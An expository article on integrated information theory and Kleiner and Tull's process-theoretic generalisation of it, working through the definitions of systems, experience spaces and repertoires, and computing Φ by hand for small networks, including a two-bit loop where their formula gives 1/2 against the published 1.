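# Generalising integrated information theory with process theories and category theory

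## What integrated information theory computes and why it was generalised

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has revised several times since. Its central claim is that a conscious experience is identical to a particular structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. The theory includes an algorithm that takes a description of the system and its present state, and calculates which part is conscious, how much consciousness there is, and this structure, which is supposed to match what the experience is like.

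Tononi's group wrote the algorithm for small networks of discrete units, typically logic gates that are either on or off. In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull removed this restriction by identifying the minimum input the algorithm needs. Any theory of physical systems that supplies this input, including quantum theory, gives rise to its own integrated information theory. They call the general scheme a generalised IIT.

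### From experience to causes

IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain, whereas most neuroscientists who study consciousness start from the brain and look for activity that accompanies reports of experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) set out version 3.0 of the theory in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. They begin with five "axioms", properties that they think nobody can doubt an experience has. According to these axioms, an experience exists and has parts, such as a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right. It is specific, which makes it different from an immense number of other possible experiences. It is also integrated, so someone who sees the word SONO does not have one experience of SO and another of NO. Finally, it is definite, meaning that it includes some things and excludes others.

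Each axiom has a corresponding "postulate", a condition that a physical system must meet if it is to have experiences of that kind. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version of the theory, describes the step from axiom to postulate as an "inference to a good explanation" rather than a deduction, so a reader can accept every axiom and still dispute the postulates. The postulates assume that to exist physically is to be able to take and make a difference. A part of a system therefore counts, from the system's own point of view, only if the rest of the system can affect it and it can affect the rest. Much of the algorithm keeps track of this requirement.

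The algorithm takes as input a table and the network's current state, which is given by which units are on and which are off. For every state the network could be in, the table gives the probability of each state it might go to next. In principle, an experimenter would fill in the table by putting the network into each possible state in turn and recording what follows, because observation alone might never reveal what the network would do in states it seldom visits.

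### A network of two units

Oizumi and colleagues describe a toy light sensor that illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. It has two units, a detector D and a predictor P. D receives two inputs from the light outside and one from P, and it switches on when at least two of the three are on. P switches on when D was on a moment earlier. Suppose that exactly one of the outside inputs stays on. Then each unit's state at the next step will be a copy of the other's state now. Suppose also that both units are on now.

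The fact that D is on now is enough to show that P was on one step ago, since D copies P, and that P will be on one step from now, since P copies D. If D's state were unknown, P would be equally likely to be on or off at each of those times. In IIT, the part whose present state does the constraining is the *mechanism*, here D, and the part whose past or future state it constrains is the *purview*, here P. The probabilities that D's present state gives for P's past state form D's *cause repertoire*, and those for P's future state form its *effect repertoire*.

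Cutting the link between D and P and feeding in random noise in place of the signal returns both repertoires to even odds. The size of this loss is *φ* ("small phi"), the distance between a repertoire and the nearest version of it that can be computed after splitting the mechanism and the purview into parts. Larger mechanisms can be split in many ways, and the algorithm uses the split that changes the repertoire least, so a mechanism counts as integrated only if every split changes the repertoire. The algorithm also takes the smaller of the values for the past and the future, because the theory requires both a cause and an effect.

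D and P together do not form a third mechanism, even though their joint state fixes the past and future of both units. Everything the pair fixes follows from what D fixes about P and what P fixes about D, so splitting the pair into those two parts loses no information and φ is zero.

When a mechanism has several possible purviews, the algorithm keeps only the ones with the highest φ, which Oizumi and colleagues call the core cause and core effect. A mechanism together with its core cause, core effect and φ is a *concept*. The light sensor has two concepts, one for each unit.

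The algorithm then tests the whole system in the same way, cutting it by replacing one part's influence on another with noise, in one direction only, and recomputing all the concepts. The integrated information of the whole system, *Φ* ("big phi"), is the distance between the old and new collections of concepts for the cut that changes the collection least. In IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness and the collection of concepts is its quality. In the light sensor, cutting D's influence on P destroys both concepts, because D loses its effect and P loses its cause. Oizumi and colleagues calculate a Φ of 1 and accept that the sensor is therefore minimally conscious. They describe its experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". A heat sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience, because neither concept refers to light.

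A larger network contains many overlapping sets of units, and several may have a positive Φ. The algorithm selects the set with the highest value, called a *complex*, and rules out consciousness in every set that overlaps with it. Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units in which one pair scores 0.17, the full trio 0.13 and one member of the pair alone 0.04, on the measure that version 4.0 uses for this selection. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit counts as part of its surroundings. In a bigger network, the leftover units may form lesser complexes of their own, and the most integrated complex in the whole network is the *major complex*. The axiom behind this selection rule is probably the least secure of the theory's starting points. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, regard it as reasonable but concede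 that, unlike the other axioms, it is not obvious from introspection.

### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

If we replace P with an output unit O that D drives but that sends nothing back, the device still detects light. Within the pair, D now has an effect but no cause, and O has a cause but no effect, so no concept survives and there is no complex. Oizumi and colleagues extend the argument to networks of any size in which signals travel only forwards. They also construct two networks that turn the same inputs into the same outputs for at least four time steps. One has feedback and contains a complex with 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76, while the other is larger and has no feedback. According to IIT, only the network with feedback is conscious.

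Conventional digital computers contain feedback, but the theory's proponents reach a similar conclusion about them. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer as a whole would probably not form a single causal entity and would break down into many parts with little causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this conclusion even to a computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain. The conclusion depends on how the physical components affect one another, not on the function a program computes. The theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon, and it implies that an artificial brain whose physical causes were arranged much like those of a natural brain would be conscious.

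### The trouble with discrete units

Proponents of IIT present it as a fundamental theory for determining whether any piece of matter is conscious. Such a theory ought to apply to the systems that physics describes. But version 3.0 applies only to systems that have a finite set of states, change in discrete time steps and are *Markovian*, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

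The calculation relies on these simplifications. To measure what a mechanism contributes, the algorithm needs a baseline on which every state is equally likely. This is easy to define for a finite list of states, but not for a quantity such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which varies continuously and has no sharp upper or lower bound. The Markovian condition matters because the repertoires are supposed to follow from the present state. A neuron that fired recently is harder to fire again, so if a description records only whether it is firing now, it omits information that affects what the neuron will do next, and the probabilities the algorithm needs have no single value.

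Oizumi and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that analysing a brain would require either discretising continuous variables or extending the theory, and that the full calculation was unfeasible for more than about a dozen units.

In the same year Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, approached the issue from physics. Modern physics describes the world in terms of fields, quantities that have a value at every point of space and time. Measures of Φ need separate nodes, so somebody has to decide where one node ends and the next begins, which fits poorly with a theory in which consciousness is supposed to be independent of any observer. Barrett's example was again a photodiode. Described as a device with two states, it carries one bit. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among a great many states, and each stable configuration of its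 electromagnetic field excludes countless others, so a description in terms of the field would give a different figure. Barrett suggested that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to fundamental fields, in the brain's case the electromagnetic field, and called for a formula to measure that information but did not supply one.

Defenders of IIT answer the charge that its choice of units is arbitrary by saying that the correct grain is whichever one maximises integrated information, although nobody has yet worked out how to search all the possible grains of a real system. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) reports that Tononi and Koch conceded the difficulty about continuity but suggested that spacetime may not be fundamentally continuous. Barrett and colleagues do not rule this out at the very smallest scales, but they note that field theories describe physics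 at every observable scale and that IIT has never derived its discrete units from a theory of quantum spacetime. That seems right, and it leaves the appeal to discrete spacetime speculative.

### From quantum IIT to the present

In 2018, Paolo Zanardi, Michael Tomka and Lorenzo Campos Venuti took a different route towards physics by adapting the algorithm to quantum systems. Their version did not answer Barrett, who had wanted to bypass quantum effects altogether, because it still divides a system into separate units and moves it forward in steps. But there were now two algorithms with the same outline and different contents, so it was natural to ask what they had in common. In *Integrated Information in Process Theories*, Tull and Kleiner (2020) name the quantum version as a major motivation for their work. Tull gave the broader reason in *Generalised integrated information theories*, a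 talk at an Oxford conference in September 2019: a theory proposed as fundamental should extend beyond simple classical systems.

Kleiner and Tull also objected that Tononi's group had presented IIT largely through worked examples, which they thought hid its mathematical structure and made it harder to analyse or criticise. Their two papers circulated as preprints in 2020 and appeared in journals in 2021. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* separates the general algorithm from the particular ingredients that version 3.0 uses. *Integrated Information in Process Theories* shows how to obtain such ingredients from any suitable *process theory*, a mathematical account of systems and the processes that act on them, in sequence or in parallel.

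Neither paper defends IIT as true or judges whether computers are conscious. Kleiner and Tull call the theory promising, but they say that they "neither motivate nor criticize" their mathematical structures as models of consciousness, and that they aim to recover version 3.0 of the theory. Tull and Kleiner set out only to show that one can study IIT with category theory, the branch of mathematics to which process theories belong.

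Version 4.0 followed in 2023, after both papers, with new measures and an explicit treatment of how concepts overlap. It kept the old restrictions. Albantakis and colleagues still assume discrete updates and a finite set of states. They also assume that the units' next states are statistically independent of one another given the present state of the whole. They describe the theory as work in progress.

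In the most recent assessment of IIT, from April 2026, Barrett and colleagues admire much of the theory, including its account of why visual space feels extended, but conclude that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The main obstacle is memory. A system is not Markovian if its next state depends on its earlier states as well as its present one. The algorithm has to compare every possible grain of description, so Φ is undefined if the system is not Markovian at even one grain, and brains are not Markovian at the grains that modellers normally use. Researchers have instead measured proxies for Φ in patients and sleeping people. The best proxy measures the diversity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. This diversity drops reliably in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but no known formula relates it to Φ in a realistic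 model of a brain.

Kleiner and Tull proposed getting around the memory problem by defining the repertoires from a system's whole trajectory through time. Barrett and colleagues doubt that this works, because the algorithm must at some point treat the present state of one part of the system as unknown and average over the possibilities. If the past also matters, an average over present states does not determine what the other parts will do. This objection applies to the repertoires, which the generalised algorithm takes as given, and not to the algorithm itself. Applying the algorithm to a brain still requires finding repertoires that make sense there. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the only solution may be to drop past and future states from the calculation and use the structure of the present state alone, which would be a considerable change to a theory based on causes and effects.

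## Specifying the systems, the experiences and the repertoires

The generalised algorithm is short, and most of the work in using it is preparing the input. Kleiner and Tull specify that input in six definitions, which cover a class of physical systems, a kind of mathematical space for experiences, and a pair of repertoires for every system. Each definition includes only what the algorithm uses, so it leaves choices to whoever applies the algorithm.

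Kleiner and Tull illustrate the first definition with a network of three units, which is enough to show every ingredient. The units A, B and C are each either on or off, and each takes input from the other two. A and B are OR gates, so each switches on if at least one of its inputs was on one step earlier. C is an XOR gate, which switches on if exactly one of its inputs was on. Suppose A is on now and B and C are off.

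### Systems, subsystems and cuts

A *system class* is a collection of systems. Each system S must come with:

- a set of states, St(S);
- for every state s, a set of subsystems, each with a state of its own that s induces;
- a set of decompositions, one of which, written 1, is the trivial decomposition that splits nothing;
- for every decomposition z, a cut system Sᶻ and a corresponding cut state.

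The network has eight states. It also has eight subsystems, one for each subset of its units, including the empty subset, as the definition requires. Its decompositions are the ways of dividing the units into two groups.

The subsystems depend on the state because version 3.0 freezes the units outside a subsystem in their current state. If we take B and C as a subsystem, A stays on. B then switches on regardless of what C does, and C switches on exactly when B was off, so Kleiner and Tull relabel the two gates TRUE and NOT. If A had been off, B would copy C and C would copy B, which is how the light sensor is wired. B and C therefore form a subsystem with feedback only when A is off.

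The abstract definition allows the units outside a subsystem to be either frozen or averaged over. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) uses version 4.0 and averages over these units when calculating the subsystem's causes, and notes that the result depends on this convention.

Suppose a cut separates A from B and C by replacing every connection between the two groups with a source of noise that is on half the time. A then receives two random signals and switches on with probability 3/4. C switches on with probability 1/2, because an XOR gate with one random input has a random output. B switches on with certainty if C was on, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. Kleiner and Tull draw this symmetric cut, but version 3.0 cuts in one direction only, so A could stop influencing B and C but still receive input from both. The definition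 again allows either kind of cut. It would even allow a cut that changes nothing, although with the usual distances every system would then have a Φ of zero.

The class must include the subsystems and cut versions of every system in it. A class containing the three-unit network must therefore also include the TRUE and NOT pair, the copying pair, every noisy version that a cut produces, and the subsystems and cuts of all of these. When cuts introduce noise, a class that starts with deterministic gates must also include probabilistic ones.

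Kleiner and Tull also assume that a system has a finite number of subsystems, and that this number stays the same in every state and after every cut. The algorithm compares the intact system with the cut one subsystem by subsystem, so the two lists of subsystems must have the same length. The distance between the lists also depends on how their entries are paired, and two lists of eight can be paired in thousands of ways. In the network the right pairing is obvious: B and C before the cut go with B and C after it. For less familiar systems, somebody has to specify the pairing. Kleiner and Tull suggest giving each system a fixed set of labels for its subsystems as a way of handling infinitely many of them, and these labels would also determine the pairing.

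The trivial decomposition needs similar care. In the network, it puts all three units in the first group and none in the second. The reverse, with all three in the second group, also separates nothing. Tull and Kleiner call these decompositions 1 and 0. The algorithm must exclude both when it looks for the split that does the least damage. Otherwise it will always find a split that does no damage, and every φ and Φ will be zero. Anyone who writes decompositions as ordered pairs, which is convenient for one-way cuts, must exclude 0 explicitly.

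In the network, every subsystem corresponds to a decomposition, since choosing some units also separates them from the rest. The definition does not require this correspondence, or even that a system have basic units. Tull and Kleiner point out that more general decompositions would allow for physical systems that can be divided but are not made of any finite set of elementary parts.

Each member of the class is a model of a physical system, so descriptions of the same brain neuron by neuron and region by region are two different members. This matters because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, the output of IIT depends on three choices of grain: how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step to use, and what to count as a component's state. The generalised algorithm compares only the subsystems of a single system, so it does not by itself look for the grain with the most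 integrated information. The definition seems to permit coarser descriptions among a system's subsystems, but in the examples that Kleiner and Tull work out, the subsystems are always subsets of the units.

### Experiences as points in a space

The algorithm ends with an experience, so it needs a mathematical object to stand for one. An *experience space* is a set E with three pieces of structure. Every element e has an intensity ‖e‖, a non-negative number that will eventually serve as Φ. Any two elements e and f have a distance d(e, f), which is also a non-negative number. And it is possible to multiply any element by a number r ≥ 0 to obtain another element, r·e, subject to three laws:

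‖r·e‖ = r‖e‖, r·(s·e) = (rs)·e, 1·e = e.

Multiplying an experience by a number raises or lowers its intensity. There is no operation for adding two experiences, and no law connects the distance between experiences with anything else. For example, Kleiner and Tull don't require that doubling two experiences doubles the distance between them, because the algorithm never needs this.

The same definition covers whole experiences and *proto-experiences*, Kleiner and Tull's term for the pieces from which the algorithm assembles them. In version 3.0, a proto-experience is a probability distribution with an intensity attached. The name does not imply that anyone experiences one.

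A standard way to build an experience space starts from a metric space, a set X whose distance obeys the usual rules: it is the same in both directions, it is zero only between a point and itself, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the three-unit network, X is the set of probability distributions over the eight states. Version 3.0 measures the distance between two distributions by how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The experience space is then X × R⁺, the set of pairs (x, r) in which x is a point of X and r is a non-negative number. Its structure is

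‖(x, r)‖ = r, r·(x, s) = (x, rs), d((x, r), (y, s)) = r·d(x, y).

This distance is not a metric, even though X has one. Let x and y be one unit apart in X. The distance from (x, 2) to (y, 1) is 2, but the distance back is 1. The distance from (x, 2) to (x, 1) is zero, although the points differ in intensity. A detour can also be shorter than the direct route. Going from (x, 2) to (y, 1) by way of (x, 0) gives a total distance of zero, because the first leg stays at x and the second starts from an intensity of zero.

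The asymmetry is needed because version 3.0 weights a cut's effect on each concept by the concept's φ in the intact system. The factor r supplies this weight, so the intact system has to come first in the formula. If the order were reversed, the weight would be the concept's φ after the cut, and a concept that the cut had destroyed would contribute nothing. The light sensor, which loses both of its concepts, would then have a Φ of 0 instead of 1.

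Kleiner and Tull present this as one of several ways to turn a metric space into an experience space. The formula d(x, y) + |r − s|, for instance, gives a true metric and also satisfies the definition. It would generally produce different values of Φ, so the choice of distance matters.

Experience spaces can be combined. The product of E and F consists of pairs (e, f), with

d((e, f), (e′, f′)) = d(e, e′) + d(f, f′), ‖(e, f)‖ = max(‖e‖, ‖f‖), r·(e, f) = (r·e, r·f).

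Distances add up in the product, but a pair whose members both have an intensity of 0.5 has an intensity of 0.5, not 1. The algorithm uses the product to build larger spaces from the space of proto-experiences, so only that space has to be supplied for each system. An experience of the three-unit network has a cause part and an effect part for each of eight subsystems, so it belongs to a product of sixteen copies of the proto-experience space.

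### Repertoires and their decompositions

In the light sensor, a repertoire was a set of probabilities, and φ measured how much it changed when its mechanism and purview were split. The general definition keeps the splitting but does not require probabilities. Let D be any set with one element marked as 1, such as the set of decompositions of a system, where 1 means no split. A *decomposition* of an element e of an experience space E is a map ē: D → E that gives, for each split z, the element ē(z) that replaces e after that split. The only condition is that ē(1) = e, so e is unchanged when nothing is split.

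In one example, the mechanism is A, the purview is B and C together, and the repertoire describes the past. Since A is on now, at least one of B and C was on one step ago. Version 3.0 starts by treating all earlier states as equally likely, so the resulting distribution, e, assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the three remaining states. When the mechanism and purview are split, A constrains only part of the purview or none of it, and the rest returns to a uniform distribution.

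| What A still constrains | B and C both on | Only B on | Only C on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C (no split) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C only | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The whole table is the decomposition of e, and its top row is ē(1). The algorithm finds φ by searching for the row nearest to the top one.

A mechanism with more than one unit can be divided. A and B together determine that C will switch on at the next step, because exactly one of them is on. Either of them alone leaves C equally likely to be on or off, so separating them removes everything they jointly determine about C. Each split of a mechanism M and a purview P therefore pairs a decomposition of M with a decomposition of P. Kleiner and Tull write the set of these pairs as D(M,P) = D(M) × D(P), where the pair that splits neither counts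 as 1.

A *cause-effect repertoire* for a system S consists of a space of proto-experiences, PE(S), and, for each state s and each choice of M and P among the subsystems, two elements of that space,

causₛ(M, P) and effₛ(M, P),

each with a decomposition over D(M,P). In each of its states, the three-unit network has 64 combinations of mechanism and purview, and so needs 128 such elements.

All of them belong to the same space, whatever their purview. The distribution in the top row of the table concerns only B and C, so it has to be extended to all eight states of the network. Version 3.0 does this by giving the remaining units the probabilities they would have if no mechanism constrained them, so A's two possible past states are equally likely. The extension matters because a cut may change the purview of a mechanism's core cause, and the algorithm has to measure the distance between the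 distributions before and after the cut.

A *cause-effect structure* supplies a repertoire for every system in the class. It must satisfy one condition, that PE(S) = PE(Sᶻ) for every decomposition z. Without it, the intact system and the cut system would have repertoires in different spaces, with no distance between them to measure. The network meets the condition because noise on a connection changes what the units do but not which states they can be in. The condition would fail if cutting removed a unit and so shrank the space. It applies only to the space, so the repertoires may change, and must change for Φ to be positive. Even the set of states may change, as long as the proto-experiences stay in the same space.

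Kleiner and Tull make one further assumption outside the six definitions, that the experience space of a subsystem M can be placed inside that of the whole system S. They need this because the conscious part of S may be a proper subsystem M, in which case the algorithm produces an experience in M's space, which must then be counted as an experience of S. They expect a natural way to do this in most cases. For the network, one can extend a distribution over the states of B and C by adding even odds for A.

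### What the definitions leave out

St(S) can be any set, so the states need not be binary or even finite in number. The definition includes no rule for how one state leads to the next, and time enters only if whoever supplies the cuts and repertoires uses it. It also includes no probabilities, so it does not assume that all states are equally likely beforehand, or that the units' next states are statistically independent given the present one (conditional independence). Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, a doctoral thesis that reprints both papers, describes it as a surprising discovery that much of the structure that had seemed essential to IIT's description of experience came merely from the network-like systems used in earlier presentations.

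Because the six definitions leave so much out, little follows from them. They do not even guarantee that a class contains a system with a Φ above zero. Mayeux proves much more about a concrete version of the theory, using a ring of N binary units. Each unit takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, so it switches on when an odd number of the three were on. If N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the ring as a whole is more integrated than any of its parts. On the measure that version 4.0 uses to select complexes, the whole always scores above 4 and every part below 4. When all the units are on, Φ also grows rapidly with the size of the ring, and for twenty units it exceeds 26 million. The proofs, which a computer has checked line by line, depend on assumptions that Kleiner and Tull drop, namely that the units are binary and that the probabilities for the next state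 factorise unit by unit. The ring's rule is also reversible, which is why N cannot be a multiple of 3, and so its present state determines its past as fully as its future.

The definitions also contain no account of causation. The names "cause" and "effect" suit the repertoires of the classical and quantum versions, but the general definition doesn't guarantee that they suit any others. If we swapped the two repertoires in every system, Φ would stay the same, because the algorithm takes the smaller of the two φ values and adds the two distances.

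The general definition does not require repertoires to describe causation. If two unconnected clocks always show the same time, for example, one could derive an effect repertoire from records of how often each reading of one clock followed each reading of the other. One could then predict the second clock's next reading exactly from the first clock's present reading. Splitting the clocks would lose that information, so the effect repertoire would have a positive φ even though neither clock affects the other. Version 3.0 avoids this mistake because its probabilities must cover every possible state, including those in which the clocks disagree.

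Tull and Kleiner say that the repertoires should satisfy axioms that guarantee a causal interpretation if they are "to be fit for their name", but their paper does not supply these axioms. Ideally, they say, the axioms would leave only one possible choice of repertoires in any given theory of physical processes.

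## Running the algorithm on a two-bit system

In version 3.0 a system needs at least two units to have a positive Φ, because nobody can cut a single unit in two. The smallest example is a pair of bits, A and B, that copy each other at every step:

a′ = b, b′ = a.

The light sensor's two units, A and B, swap states at each step. If A is on and B is off, written (1,0), the loop alternates between (1,0) and (0,1). The quantum counterpart is an operation that swaps two qubits.

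We can run the whole algorithm on this loop by hand and check the result against a published answer. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, recalculated ten published examples and followed up every tie between cores. Only the loop gave a single value of Φ, which was 1. Kleiner and Tull's formulas, followed to the letter, give 1/2.

### One operation at two levels

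The algorithm starts from an element e of an experience space and a decomposition of it, which supplies a replacement ē(z) for every split z. The *integration level* of e is its distance from the nearest replacement:

φ(e) = min d(e, ē(z)), over every z except 1.

The algorithm then gives e an intensity equal to this number. To do so it first normalises e, which means rescaling it to an intensity of 1. The result is ê = (1/‖e‖)·e, or e itself if its intensity is already zero. Multiplying by φ gives the *integration scaling*:

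ι(e) = φ(e)·ê.

If some split leaves e unchanged, ι(e) has an intensity of zero.

There are usually several candidates, one element e_M for each subsystem M. The *core* of this collection is the subsystem C whose element has the highest φ, and the algorithm passes ι(e_C) to the next step. When there are separate collections of causes and effects, the algorithm finds the core of each and rescales both core elements to the smaller of their integration levels.

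The algorithm first applies this operation to mechanisms. It fixes a mechanism M and varies the purview P, so causₛ(M, P) and effₛ(M, P) form the two collections. The resulting rescaled pair is the concept of M. The *Q-shape* of the system is the list of the concepts of all its mechanisms.

A Q-shape is itself a point in an experience space, and it has a decomposition too. For every cut z, the algorithm recomputes all the concepts in the cut system Sᶻ, and the new Q-shape serves as the replacement. The formula for φ therefore applies again without any change, and the number it gives is the Φ of that system. The algorithm repeats this for every subsystem. The core of this last collection is the major complex, and its rescaled Q-shape is the experience:

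E(S, s) = (Φ/‖Q‖)·Q, with Φ(S, s) = ‖E(S, s)‖,

where Q is the Q-shape of the major complex. Hanson and Walker, who write version 3.0 out as pseudocode, describe six nested minimisations and maximisations. Kleiner and Tull reduce these to a single routine that runs once on repertoires and once on Q-shapes. This makes the definition shorter, although the amount of calculation stays the same.

### The concepts of the loop

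The loop has four subsystems (A, B, the pair and the empty one), so there are 16 combinations of mechanism and purview. The next table leaves out combinations where either is empty, because they constrain nothing. Each row gives the probabilities for the four states of the loop, with A's state written first. One table covers both causes and effects because swapping the two bits twice restores them, so the present state gives the same probabilities for the past and the future.

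| Mechanism | Purview | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (on) | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A (on) | B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A (on) | A and B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B (off) | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B (off) | B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B (off) | A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
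| A and B | A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A as the mechanism and B as the purview, A being on means that B was on one step ago and will be on one step from now, but it doesn't determine A's own past or future state. The only split that makes a difference here separates the mechanism from the purview. It changes the distribution so that all four states are equally likely. This requires moving a quarter of the probability from 01 to 00 and another quarter from 11 to 10. Each move changes one bit, so the distance between the two distributions, which is φ, is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

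The split in this example pairs the mechanism A with an empty purview and the purview B with an empty mechanism. A program that excluded splits with empty parts would have no split to compare, so it could not calculate φ for A.

If we add A to the purview, the probabilities stay the same but φ falls to zero. A's present state does not constrain A's past or future, so a split can separate the added unit without losing anything. The core purview of A is therefore B alone. By the same reasoning, the core purview of B is A, again with a φ of 1/2.

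As in the light sensor, the pair has no concept, even though its units together determine everything. Of the seven distinct ways to split the pair over the whole loop, the one that keeps A with B and B with A loses nothing. The split that keeps each unit with itself loses everything, at a distance of 1. The Q-shape has four entries, with intensity 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B, and zero for both the pair and the empty mechanism.

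### Cutting the loop

A one-way cut from A to B replaces B's input with random noise, while A still copies B. The current state stays (1,0). A is on, so B was on one step ago, and A still has its cause. But A no longer affects anything, so its effect repertoire returns to even odds. B's present state came from noise and carries no information about the past, but it still determines A's next state.

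| Concept | Cause before | Cause after | Effect before | Effect after | φ before | φ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B was on | B was on | B will be on | even odds | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | A was off | even odds | A will be off | A will be off | 1/2 | 0 |

Each concept has lost either its cause or its effect, so both drop to a φ of zero. To measure the damage, Kleiner and Tull add up, over all mechanisms M,

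φ(M) × (distance between the old and new causes + distance between the old and new effects),

where φ(M) is the value before the cut. A's cause has not moved and its effect has moved by 1/2, so A contributes 1/2 × (0 + 1/2) = 1/4. B contributes 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4. The total is 1/2. The cut from B to A gives the same total by symmetry, so the pair has a Φ of 1/2.

The algorithm also has to consider A and B as systems on their own, but in the state (1,0) each leads to a contradiction. When A is the system, B stays frozen off. A copies B, so A should be off too, but it is on. No earlier state of A could have led to its present state, so there are no probabilities from which to form a cause repertoire. Kleiner and Tull handle such cases by using even odds with an intensity of zero, which makes the distance to anything else zero. The same applies to B.

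A single unit has no cuts, so the minimum over its cuts is undefined. Oizumi and colleagues avoid the problem by not counting single units as candidates. Someone who programs the general formulas should explicitly set this minimum to zero, because many programming conventions treat the minimum of an empty list as infinite, and a single unit would then be selected as the major complex.

With the single units ruled out, the pair is the major complex. Its Q-shape has an intensity of 1/2, the same as its Φ, so the final rescaling changes nothing and the experience is the Q-shape itself.

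It is less clear what this implies about the quality of the experience. Oizumi and colleagues hold that the light sensor has the same experience in all four states, because its two concepts are symmetrical. In Kleiner and Tull's experience space, however, the states (1,0) and (1,1) give different points. A's concept is the same in both, but B's concept refers to A being off in one and on in the other. The cause and effect repertoires of B's concept each differ by 1, so with a weight of 1/2 the two experiences are 1 apart. Kleiner and Tull think this distance should ultimately reflect how similar the experiences are for whoever has them. To agree with Oizumi and colleagues, they would have to count Q-shapes as identical when they differ only in which state of a unit is called "on".

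### Why the original rule gives 1

The missing half comes from the treatment of concepts that a cut destroys. In the original version 3.0, the distance between two collections of concepts is the smallest total movement of φ that turns one into the other. When a concept disappears and no other concept can take its φ, the φ moves to the *null concept*, whose cause and effect repertoires are those that hold when no mechanism constrains anything. For the loop, both repertoires give every state equal probability.

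A's concept lies 1/2 from the null concept on both the cause side and the effect side. It makes no difference that A's cause survived the cut, because the concept as a whole is gone.

| | Kleiner and Tull's formula | Original rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's concept | 1/2 × (0 + 1/2) = 1/4 | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |
| B's concept | 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4 | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |
| Φ | 1/2 | 1 |

The original rule therefore gives the published value, and Kleiner and Tull's formula gives half of it. A symmetric cut would destroy the causes and effects of both concepts, and both rules would give 1. Under the original rule, the final rescaling doubles the intensity of both concepts.

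Kleiner and Tull say at the end of their appendix that they have left out the null concept, which they attribute to a supplement to Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), *PyPhi*, the paper that introduced the software Tononi's group uses to calculate Φ. They add, mistakenly, that none of the other papers they consider describes this step. Oizumi and colleagues describe it in the main text of their 2014 paper and use it in their worked example, where the weakest cut destroys four of six concepts. Kleiner and Tull also say that their ingredients yield precisely version 3.0, which is true for the loop's repertoires and concepts but not for its Φ.

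The original rule seems to fit the theory better. After the cut, A has a cause but no effect, so by the theory's own standard it contributes nothing, and it is odd to count less damage because one of its repertoires survived. The original rule also avoids an arbitrary choice. Kleiner and Tull's formula needs a core's repertoire, but a mechanism whose φ is zero over every purview has no unique core. In the loop every choice gives even odds, but in other systems the choice could affect the result.

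The difference is not always a factor of two, because a cut may destroy both the cause and the effect of some concepts but only one of them for others. The two rules could therefore rank subsystems differently and select different major complexes.

To repair this, Kleiner and Tull suggest marking one point of the space of proto-experiences as null and redefining the distance. If a concept's intensity is zero after the cut, the new distance would be measured from the old repertoire to the null point instead of to the new repertoire. This restores the value of 1 for the loop. In general, the past and the future need separate null points. For example, Hanson and Walker work through a system of an AND gate and an OR gate, for which the unconstrained past is uniform but the unconstrained future has probabilities of 3/16, 9/16, 1/16 and 3/16. One could label each proto-experience as past or future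 and give each label its own null point.

Even then, the distance would not fully match the original rule. The original rule also counts any φ that a surviving concept loses, and it lets φ move from one mechanism's concept to another's when that gives a smaller distance. Kleiner and Tull's distance compares each mechanism only with itself and, apart from the proposed test for zero, ignores intensities after the cut. To reproduce the original rule in full, they would have to change how distances combine in a product of experience spaces, which is part of the general definition, whereas the simpler repair needs only a different choice of ingredient.

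Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, object that under both rules Φ depends on the shapes of the repertoires, and so mixes the quantity of consciousness with its quality. They recommend separating the two. Version 4.0 moves in this direction. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* explains that the newer algorithm first finds the most integrated set of units, then calculates Φ by adding up the φ values of its concepts and of the overlaps between them. This sum involves no distance between Q-shapes, so it needs no rule for destroyed concepts.

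### The cost of an exact answer

The loop took little work because most of its rows were trivial or symmetrical. A program without shortcuts would make 138 comparisons between repertoires to find the two-bit system's major complex, and this number grows very fast with the size of the system.

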